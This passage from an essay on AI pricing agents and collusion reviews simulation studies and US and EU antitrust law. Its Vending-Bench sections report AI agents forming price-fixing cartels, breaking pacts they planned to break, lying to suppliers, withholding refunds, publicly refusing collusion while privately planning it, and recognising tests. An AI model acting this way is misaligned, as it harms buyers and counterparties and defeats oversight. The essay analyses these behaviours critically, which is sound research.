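The fourth and fifth agents both charged about twice their cost and made about one and a half times the competitive profit. A rival could safely undercut the sellers trained against tit-for-tat, because they had learned not to cut prices themselves but hadn't learned to respond to a cut. The sellers trained against a cheat matched a 10 percent cut in full, and the rival lost money on the cut.

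A high price can therefore have at least three causes. The first is a punishing strategy, in which each seller keeps its price high and responds to a rival's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu found this strategy in the Q-learners. The evidence for it in GPT-5.2 is weaker, because GPT-5.2 matched price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The strategy was fragile among the Qwen agents. Only four of the nine training runs against the cheat produced sellers that enforced a high price, and even those sellers could not deter cuts of 5 percent or less.

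Sellers can also keep prices high out of habit, without reacting to each other's prices. The sellers trained against tit-for-tat charge the same high price whatever their rival does, and both earn more than they would under competition. The Gemini and Claude sellers in Lee's markets may also have priced out of habit once they settled. After the first 30 periods, they answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only about a fifth of the time. However, Lee did not force the undercuts, and many may have been too small to provoke a strong response.

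Sometimes the sellers simply fail to compete. The untrained Qwen sellers charged so much that they earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. In 4 of the 20 runs of Lee's all-Gemini markets, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned about 0.034 per period. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.05 would have earned about 0.46, or 0.20 if all three rivals had matched it. Fear of a price war therefore could not justify staying at 3.00, although the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

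The test also weakens part of the earlier evidence for punishment. Tran and Yu told another model to consider only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish its rival, yet its prices still followed the rival's earlier prices. The similar pattern in Fish and colleagues' data may therefore not come from punishment. The models' notes are also unreliable evidence, since several models wrote about price wars but never waged one.

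Buyers pay the same whatever the cause, and Keppo and colleagues argue that competition policy should measure elevated prices. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that the remedy depends on the cause. A pricing habit can end as soon as one firm discovers that undercutting is profitable, whereas a strategy of punishing price cuts serves to keep undercutting unprofitable. Whether any of these kinds of parallel pricing is illegal is a separate question.

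### Is any of this cooperation in Gauthier's sense?

None of the three is enough by itself. Sellers who punish price cuts keep the price at 60 because cutting it would cost them money. For these two sellers, 60 is then both an equilibrium and an optimum, and Gauthier sees no need for constraint when an outcome is both. Sellers who fail to compete have merely overlooked a better price, so they aren't giving anything up for a joint gain either.

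A shared habit of charging high prices comes closest to constrained maximization, because each seller passes up a profitable price cut. But a constrained maximizer cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate, while an agent that ignores its rival would charge 60 even against a rival known to cheat.

Two constrained maximizers might look like punishers in Tran and Yu's test. If one of them charged 40, the other would stop expecting cooperation and charge 40 too. To distinguish them from straightforward maximizers, an experimenter would have to announce the last round or let a seller cut its price in secret. Only the straightforward maximizer would then cut its price.

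Keppo and colleagues' myopic sellers come close to such a test, since a seller that cares only about the current round treats every round as the last. Two constrained maximizers who recognized each other would still have charged the high price, but the myopic pairs competed. This suggests that the models are not constrained maximizers by default, although the agents could not inspect each other and so had little reason to expect cooperation.

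The principals might also be cooperating. Suppose A and B both use the delegate trained against tit-for-tat, and each firm learns that a 10 percent price cut would go unanswered. In Tran and Yu's market, such a cut gained a seller 39 percent of one period's competitive profit. A straightforward maximizer would order the cut. If both firms hold back because each expects the other to do the same, they are acting as constrained maximizers and carrying out their pact through their delegates' habit. If neither firm ever checks whether a cut would raise its profit, they aren't cooperating, but buyers are no better off than if they were.

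### How much simulated markets show

All these pricing experiments use much the same simulated market. Costs never change, no new seller can enter, and a formula stands in for the buyers, so they cannot store the product, look for a supplier elsewhere or organize a boycott. Fish and colleagues did find high prices when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. But the experiments often have few runs, and many of the models are far from the best available. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible, and he expects his ranking of the models to go out of date.

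The field evidence is about older kinds of software, or about AI pricing in general. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, who found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This may be because successful firms are more likely to hire people for these jobs. Lee mentions Musolff, who found price patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay, who show that all sellers' prices can rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. A price increase after automation is therefore not necessarily a result of collusion.

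Sellers have begun to use language models. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines sets some of its domestic fares with generative AI, but they consider such uses too recent to have produced much public data. The simulations show that agents given an ordinary instruction to maximize profit can reach high prices without exchanging messages. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real markets or how much it costs buyers.

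Tran and Yu's test would be hard to repeat on a delegate already in use, because nobody can copy a real market and rerun it. They suggest testing the delegate in a replica of its market, or comparing markets where a firm cuts its price with similar ones where it doesn't. Testing in a replica would require access to the delegate, which a firm has little reason to grant if it profits from the high price.

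## Price pacts and rigged bids among AI agents that can communicate

Two delegates can agree on a price of 60 in a single exchange of messages, but either can still break its promise. Researchers who let agents communicate therefore have to count how many pacts the agents keep as well as how many they make.

### Vending machines on the same street

Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has AI agents run simulated businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. The agent is told that profit is its primary goal and that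 it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year.

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. In the July 2026 round, according to TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. A constrained maximizer would have had trouble recognizing another except by its behavior.

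Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, organized a cartel in the Arena. Claude World, a website that summarized the results, reports that the model recruited all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of water did rise to $3 and quotes the model as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" But Opus 4.6 also exploited its rivals by steering them to expensive suppliers, which it denied months later, and by selling chocolate bars at a considerable markup to those desperate for stock.

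Anthropic's next models showed no steady trend in collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on five Arena games between Opus 4.8, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did.

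Andon Labs also ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. That accounts for only part of the difference, because after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice Opus 4.8's.

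GPT-5.5's refusals probably helped the simulated customers. A single seller outside a pact can protect every buyer by undercutting it, if it has enough stock, and it earns more by doing so. Fable 5 finished last in these games, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It also earned less than the older Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone, so its cartels evidently didn't make up for its other weaknesses as a shopkeeper.

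An agent can refuse a price-fixing agreement and still plan to collude. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 answered a cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match the other seller's prices. If it had carried out the plan, it would have been attempting tacit collusion, and customers would have paid about as much as under an explicit agreement.

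### A floor that lasted less than a day

In July 2026 the Arena brought together Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

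According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight, and the next day it lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it, although Sol had been the first to break the price-fixing agreement it wanted enforced. Management sent the same automatic reply to every message and took no action.

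Undercutting by a penny was worth a lot to Sol, assuming that all customers buy from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, each of the three sellers earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, or about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that alone charges $2.14 earns 64 cents from every customer, nearly three times as much. Once the others match that price, each seller earns about a third of a cent less per customer than it did under the pact. At that rate, it would take 127 days to cancel out the gain from one day of undercutting.

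Sol therefore stood to gain from its breach if its rivals only matched the new price, as Opus 5 did, but to lose if they responded with a price war.

The breach also did very little for the customers. When the three sellers were charging $2.15 for a bottle, their markup over cost was 43 percent. At $2.14 it was 42.7 percent. A broken promise helps buyers only if the price keeps falling afterwards, as it does when sellers keep undercutting each other by a penny. Fable 5 complained of such "penny wars" in its reasoning and proposed price-fixing to end them.

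### Pacts made and pacts broken

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games of the July round. It also broke more promises than the other two models combined, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Model | Average Arena balance | Truces broken in six games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
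| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 had an average balance of $11,182 when it ran a machine with no competitors, so that figure does not measure what its cartels earned. TechRepublic, which calls the balance a record, also mistakenly treats it as the result of this competition.

The agents broke fourteen truces in six games, an average of more than two per game. The share of truces they kept can't be worked out from this count, and some truces may have been about something other than a price floor. Breaking truces also did not clearly increase earnings. Opus 5 broke eleven and finished slightly behind Sol, which broke two. Kimi K3 broke only one and earned less than half as much as either, but a weak shopkeeper could earn little whether or not it kept its truces.

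Opus 5 planned several of its breaches. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 agreed to minimum prices while preparing to undercut those prices on its most profitable products. It also abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week, according to TechFeed. As long as Kimi kept to the deal, Opus 5 could benefit from Kimi's restraint while ignoring the terms itself.

These agents behaved like straightforward maximizers that used cartel talk to their own advantage. A straightforward maximizer gains a good deal from promising to charge 60, but only if the promise persuades a rival to charge 60. A constrained maximizer that expected the others to hold their prices at $2.15 would have done the same, even on the day when charging $2.14 would have nearly tripled its profit.

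However, keeping to an agreed price would not prove that the pact constrained the agents. Opus 4.6's $3 price for water is the closest these games came to a working pact, but fear of retaliation could also have kept the price up. Prices on the last day of the simulated year would be better evidence, because every agent knows when the year ends and rivals can't retaliate after that.

Opus 5 also tried arrangements that depend less on trust. It began selling stock wholesale to its competitors, offered them discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. A rival that cuts its price under such a deal loses the discount as well as the pact. Fable 5 made a similar plan in June, to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock and then dictate the competitor's prices. Controlling a rival's supplies gives a seller leverage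 regardless of what the rival is trying to maximize.

Opus 5 also proposed dividing up the products, so that each seller would have some of them to itself. Suppose A and B sell two products, each with the costs and demand of the running example. If they both sell both products at 60, each earns 1,600 a day. If they instead take one product each and still charge 60, each earns the same and buyers are no better off. Under the price pact, a seller that cuts both prices to 40 earns 2,400 for a day, a gain of 800. Under the division, a seller that starts selling the other's product at 40 keeps its own 1,600 and gains 1,200. If the sellers punish any breach by charging 40 for both products forever, the price pact holds at a discount factor of 2/3 or more, while the division requires at least 3/4. Dividing the products makes a breach easier to see, because a new item appears in the rival's machine,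 but it also makes the breach more profitable.

### Agents that turned the offer down

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported no collusion in the most recent round, four Arena games between new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Four games is a small sample, since a group of agents that colluded in half of all games would still form no cartel in four games about 6 percent of the time. Opus 5.5's thirty rejections are better evidence because they show that it noticed opportunities to collude and passed them up. Only two months earlier, its predecessor had proposed or joined a cartel in every game, so the tendency can evidently change a lot between versions of a model.

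Opus 5.5 fits neither of Gauthier's two types well. A straightforward maximizer would have accepted some of the pacts, if only to break them, and a constrained maximizer would have accepted at least those it expected its rivals to keep. Refusing every pact resembles the more scrupulous disposition, which counts an arrangement as fair only if it is fair to buyers. But Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers and denying customers refunds, so general concern for people outside its deals does not explain why it rejected the pacts. It may have learned that price-fixing in particular is forbidden.

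Competing did not seem to hurt the three agents' earnings. GPT-6 Sol ended with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930, or about $26,600 between them. The three models in the July round, which formed cartels, had about $17,600 between them. Different models played in the two rounds, and GPT-6 Sol earns 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each runs a machine alone, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion is unprofitable. But it does suggest that buying well and keeping the machine full affected an agent's balance more than its pacts did.

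For the same reason, the balances are a poor measure of how much customers lost. An agent can also raise its balance by inventing a rival quote to get a lower price from a supplier, or by withholding refunds. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over its six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still came first.

### Bidders who can talk

Whether bidders keep a promise to rig an auction depends a good deal on the form of the auction. Suppose one bidder values the painting at 100, another values it at 80, and the reserve price is 30. Their delegates exchange messages and agree that the first bidder will pay the second 25 in advance to stay out.

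In an ascending auction, the second delegate gains nothing by breaking the agreement. If it starts bidding, the first can respond, and the second would have to bid above 100 to win a painting worth 80 to its principal. Two straightforward maximizers can therefore keep the agreement with little trust in each other. The first delegate pays 30 to the seller and 25 to its partner, 25 less than it would have paid without the ring.

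In a sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder pays what it bid, the same promise is unreliable. If the first delegate bids 30, the second can bid 31 and gain 49 on top of the 25 it has already received. To be safe, the first would have to bid about 80, which is roughly what it would pay without any ring. If the 25 is due after the auction instead, the first delegate will be tempted not to pay it. A one-time ring in a sealed-bid auction therefore needs something like constrained maximizers. Bidders' willingness to cheat each other gives some protection to a town that asks for sealed bids on a bridge, though less if the same firms meet at every tender and can retaliate.

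Messages also let members of a ring deceive one another. If the second bidder values the painting at 80, her silence is worth 50 to the first bidder, and if she values it at 95, it is worth 65, so her delegate has a reason to claim 95. The vending experiments suggest that some agents would do so. Andon Labs caught Opus 5.5 multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and telling a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices.

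*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied language models acting as sellers in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Their tendency to collude also varied by model and changed with oversight and with urgent demands from an authority figure.

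A pact can be easier to keep in such a market if each seller has little to sell. Suppose five sellers have one unit each, at a cost of 20, and agree to ask for 60, but only four buyers will pay that much. A seller that keeps the agreement has a four-in-five chance of selling, so its expected profit is 32. One that asks for 59 is sure to sell and earns 39. Cheating raises its profit by about a fifth, whereas in the market for drinks, undercutting by a penny could nearly triple a seller's profit. Talk alone may be enough to keep prices up when each seller has little stock.

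### A contest, a bank balance and an imaginary street

The vending agents' only measure of success was their bank balance, and Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize it. A firm would normally also want its delegate to stay within the law and keep its customers. The high rates of collusion may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the models. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to collude in the same kind of contest.

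The agents were also competing for rank, at least in some rounds. TechRepublic describes the mission in July as making more money than the other models. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarizes Anthropic's account of an earlier test, quotes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Competing for rank changes the payoffs in the sellers' dilemma. If each of two delegates cares only about its lead over the other, neither gains anything when both charge 60 or both charge 40. A delegate that charges 40 while its rival charges 60 gets a lead of 1,200. Such a delegate has no reason to keep a pact, but it benefits from proposing one that its rival will keep, as Sol did.

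Firms mostly care about their profits rather than their ranking, so their delegates would have more to gain from a pact that lasts. The broken truces in the Arena may therefore make AI cartels look more fragile than they would be in business. This matters to buyers because a cartel is a greater threat to them when its members keep their word than when they constantly cheat.

It is harder to tell how the models' awareness of being tested affected the results. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and that Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that fixes the price of water in a simulation may be harmless elsewhere, just as a person who lies in a poker game may be honest outside it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is still reluctant to dismiss the results. Inc. Russia reports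 his view that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

Fable 5's reasoning gives Petersson some support. Early in one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, before it moved toward similar schemes. Ignorance of the rule therefore doesn't explain the collusion. Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. The company tentatively suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does most harm. If so, it would be more likely to fix prices in a real market when nobody was watching.

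Awareness can also make an agent look better than it is, because an agent that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to turn down a cartel. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals may therefore not carry over to ordinary work any more reliably than Opus 5's cartels do. Researchers could test this by comparing agents that believe the market is real with agents that know it isn't. They could also repeat the games with one instruction changed at a time, since both the models and their opponents changed between July and September, and either change could explain the different results.

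## What antitrust law counts as an agreement between AI agents

Cartel law punishes agreements among competitors rather than high prices. A single seller can charge 60 without breaking it, and so can two sellers who have not agreed on that price. Buyers who pay 60 to two AI delegates therefore have a case only if the delegates, or the firms that use them, did something a court would call an agreement.

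### Agreements, concerted practices and parallel prices

American courts judge cartels under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that all three nouns require some form of agreement, which courts describe as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Courts also ask whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably, since every contract restrains somebody. They usually weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, a test called the rule of reason.

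Courts skip the weighing when competitors agree to fix prices or divide markets. Such agreements are illegal per se because they almost always restrict competition and reduce output. A and B could not defend their pact by proving that 60 was a reasonable price. They would lose even in the earlier example of a polluting product, where 60 equaled the full cost of a unit to society.

They would also lose if they had broken the pact the next morning. The Third Circuit repeats an old Supreme Court phrase, "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", and adds that the conspirators need not always stick to them. GPT-5.6 Sol's price floor, which lasted less than a day, would have been an agreement if real firms had made it. Gauthier's question of why anyone would keep a bargain doesn't matter under the Sherman Act, because making the bargain is enough.

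European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids both anticompetitive agreements between firms and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dyes, the Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms have concluded no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. A seller that tells a rival what it will charge tomorrow may be taking part in one even if the rival promises nothing. The firms must still have some direct or indirect contact. The court has said that firms are allowed to adapt intelligently to their competitors' current and expected conduct.

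Parallel prices alone are lawful in both the United States and Europe. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. Arman Oruc, who co-chairs the antitrust practice at the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a filling station that copies the $5.50 on the sign across the street. He considers this lawful, but not if the owner yells across the street to ask whether the rival will stick to that price.

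Plaintiffs who have no record of such a conversation need additional evidence, which American courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit lists three types: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The first two prove little in a market with few sellers. A and B would each gain 200 a day from a joint price of 60, whether or not they had agreed to charge it. Each also passes up an extra 400 today by not undercutting, but fear of retaliation could explain that as well as an agreement could. The buyers therefore mostly need evidence that somebody communicated.

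### Turner, Posner and Kaplow

Lawyers have argued about this line for more than sixty years. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended it in "The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act" (1962). He argued that a seller with few rivals acts rationally when it considers how they will react, just as one with many rivals does when it takes the market price as given. He did not see how a court could order the seller to stop considering its rivals' reactions.

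Suppose that A values tomorrow's profit at 0.9 of today's and that B will answer a price cut by charging 40 forever. Keeping the price at 60 is worth 8,000 to A, and cutting it is worth 6,600. Obeying an order to ignore B's reaction would therefore cost A 1,400. An order to charge a competitive price would be easier to understand, but the judge would have to calculate that price and keep it up to date. Turner thought it more sensible to break up highly concentrated industries.

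Richard Posner replied in "Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws" (1969) that a seller with few rivals is not forced to charge a high price but has to choose to. When A raises its price to 60 and waits, it makes an offer, and B accepts by matching the price, much as a person accepts the offer of a reward by returning a lost dog. Posner concluded that section 1 already covered such conduct. An order binding both sellers to stop would not require either to act irrationally, because neither would then have a high price to protect.

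Posner later became a federal judge. In a 2015 case about the price of text messages, he again compared tacit collusion to offer and acceptance, but he accepted that it is lawful and ruled for the telephone companies.

In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow proposes to drop the agreement test. He argues that it makes liability depend on how sellers communicated, which has little to do with the damage they did. The threat of retaliation sustains a high price more easily with two sellers than with five, so two can probably manage by watching each other, while five may have to talk. A test based on communication may therefore catch the five sellers but miss the two, whose cartel is more durable. Kaplow would have courts use evidence about the market to decide whether coordination between sellers had led to prices above the competitive level.

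The main difficulty with Kaplow's approach is measuring the competitive price. Even in the simulated markets, where researchers wrote the demand formula, four AI sellers overcharged by either 11 percent or 23 percent, depending on the baseline used. Real costs and demand are much less certain. A firm that fears a court will find its price above the competitive level may also hesitate to raise it when its costs have gone up.

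Gauthier's idea of agreement doesn't match any of these. Sellers who hold their price at 60 because they fear retaliation don't need a disposition to keep agreements, so on this point Gauthier is close to Turner. Posner's idea of offer and acceptance fits Gauthier's constrained maximizers better. Suppose A posts 60 on the last day the market is open, and B matches it even though cutting to 40 would earn B another 400 and A could never retaliate. B is giving up profit to keep to a joint plan, and Gauthier would call that cooperation even if the two had never exchanged a message.

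An American court that required an exchange of messages might find no agreement in this case. It would find one between two straightforward maximizers who promised each other 60 and then both cheated, although Gauthier would say they never cooperated. If the delegates recognized each other by reading each other's code, the court would have more evidence of an agreement, because a firm that shows a rival how it sets its prices has disclosed something competitors normally keep secret. In Europe, that disclosure might be enough contact for a concerted practice.

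Kaplow's approach serves the buyers better. They lose 1,000 when the price rises from 40 to 60, whether or not the sellers talked, so in a universal agreement they would have no reason to care how the sellers reached that price. They might still accept a rule based on whether the sellers talked if courts made too many mistakes without one.

### Firms that agree and leave the work to software

If the principals themselves agree to fix prices and use delegates to carry out the plan, antitrust law clearly counts this as an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters online, pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed on prices and used pricing software to coordinate them. Topkins wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. In 2016 the British competition authority took action against Trod and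 GB eye, which had agreed not to undercut each other on posters and frames and had set up their repricing software to carry out that agreement.

In such cases, the firms and the people who made the deal are liable. The program is only a tool, though it is also useful evidence. The managers don't need to choose the price themselves. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit said that competing hotels would "undoubtedly violate" section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's pricing recommendations. If the managers of A and B agree to let their delegates find the best joint price, they have fixed the price even though neither of them knows that it will be 60.

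### Competitors that share a pricing program

It is less clear whether A and B have an agreement when they separately buy pricing advice from the same vendor. The vendor's program could look for the best price for each client given what the other charges, and recommend 40 to both. Or it could look for the highest combined profit and recommend 60 to both. A and B would not need to exchange messages, because one program would be setting both prices.

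American lawyers call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the competitors knowingly take part. The vendor is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. To prove a per se violation, plaintiffs must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on the same software, originally called Rainmaker, which the company Cendyn sells to hotels. Guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels lost in the Ninth Circuit in August 2025, while guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels won a ruling in the Third Circuit in July 2026. Both groups said that hotels gave Cendyn their nonpublic prices and occupancy figures and accepted its recommendations about 90 percent of the time.

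| | *Gibson*, Las Vegas | *Cornish-Adebiyi*, Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the court considered | Separate licenses together raised prices | Hotels fixed prices through the software |
| Rivals' nonpublic data in a hotel's recommendations | No such allegation | Alleged |
| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Result | Court upheld dismissal | Court reinstated the complaint |

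On appeal in *Gibson*, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, taken together, had restrained trade. The court compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose advice can affect a hotel's profits without making him part of the supply chain for hotel rooms. It also found that the contracts did not limit the hotels' freedom to compete. Each hotel could still gain by undercutting the others. A company may lawfully choose software because its rivals use it, as long as the companies have not agreed with one another.

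The complaint before the Third Circuit was more detailed. According to the guests, the program continuously combined each hotel's data with its competitors' data, calculated rates several times a day and loaded them directly into the hotel's system. Staff needed special permission to override a rate, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode rates. Each hotel allegedly knew that its competitors were supplying data to the same program and were unlikely to undercut its rates. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

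The judges gave particular weight to the allegation that the hotels let rooms stand empty instead of cutting rates. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, since guests also gamble. In 2017, rooms brought in only about 11 percent of the industry's revenue, and the casinos about 72 percent. The court could think of no explanation for the empty rooms except collusion. In most markets with few sellers, fear of a price war would be enough to explain why no one cut prices, but here each hotel was also losing gamblers.

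The price figures in the complaint are weaker evidence. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over that period, so general inflation could account for more than half of the increase. The pandemic also changed how people travel. But the guests did not have to prove their case yet, and the court decided only that their allegations, if true, made an agreement plausible. It warned that they would face a higher burden later.

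In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, the antitrust lawyers Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) describe a possible split between the two courts that could interest the Supreme Court, which declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026. They note that the Justice Department supported the guests in both cases, under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But the two courts may disagree less than their rulings suggest. The *Gibson* court conceded in a footnote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with others, which is roughly what the Atlantic City guests allege.

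The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization that supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit whether gas stations would be conspiring if they all used the same pricing formula in Excel. The court answered that the guests alleged much more than a shared tool. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect everyone's confidential pricing plans and then tell everyone what to charge, a program probably shouldn't do it either.

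The comparison to Bob works well for the case in front of the court, but it may put too much emphasis on confidential data. A program that sets prices for both A and B can recommend 60 using only the prices on their websites. Another program could pool their private sales records to forecast demand and still recommend 40. A program harms the buyers by aiming to maximize the sellers' combined profit. Courts look at the data partly because outsiders can identify a program's data sources more easily than its objective.

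If A and B each rent the same general-purpose language model for their delegates, and the model has no information that it is working for both, they are in much the same position as the filling stations with Excel. Under *Gibson*, two delegates that arrive at 60 because their shared model produces similar outputs have not agreed, and neither firm nor the model's developer would be liable for that alone. A developer that advertised its delegates as a way for a whole industry to avoid price wars would face a much bigger risk of liability.

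### RealPage and the new statutes

The federal government has concentrated on rents. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, and it later added several large landlords to the suit. It announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. According to ProPublica, the company must stop offering software that uses nonpublic, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents, and must stop surveying the market for such data. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that RealPage also agreed to a three-year monitorship. The Justice Department announced that the company had agreed to help with its case against the property managers.

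The settlement sets different rules for generating recommendations and for training models, a distinction that Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* regards as central. RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data at all when generating live recommendations, but it may train its models on such data once the data is at least a year old. Old data reveals little about what a rival will charge tomorrow, but a model could still learn from it that landlords as a group do better when they all hold out for higher rents.

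A federal judge has since approved the deal (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The landlord LivCor is also under a final judgment (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). Greystar, another landlord, agreed not to use pricing tools that rely on competitors' nonpublic data or attend RealPage's meetings with other landlords, Mondaq reports.

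RealPage settled with the government without paying it damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said that the settlement gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy", which seems too strong, since a settlement doesn't legalize what the Sherman Act forbids and other courts need not follow it. But firms can learn from it how to design a shared program that the government will tolerate. The settlement gives tenants little protection from a program that reads only public listings.

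Two states have passed broader rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, whether or not the data is public. It forbids using or distributing such a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and it forbids coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. The bill also lets plaintiffs sue under the state's antitrust law without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, which would have helped the Las Vegas guests with their original claim had they sued under California law. But to win, plaintiffs must still prove an agreement unless somebody was coerced.

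New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to housing but comes closer to removing the need for a rim, because a tenant does not have to show that the landlords agreed among themselves. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyzes information from several owners. So if A and B were landlords using the same vendor, they could break the law in New York by doing what the Las Vegas hotels did lawfully.

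European authorities have tried to apply existing rules to shared software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that pricing practices that are illegal offline will probably be illegal online. In 2016 the Court of Justice considered *Eturas*, a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same booking system. The system's administrator messaged them about a 3 percent cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

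### Pacts that the principals did not know about

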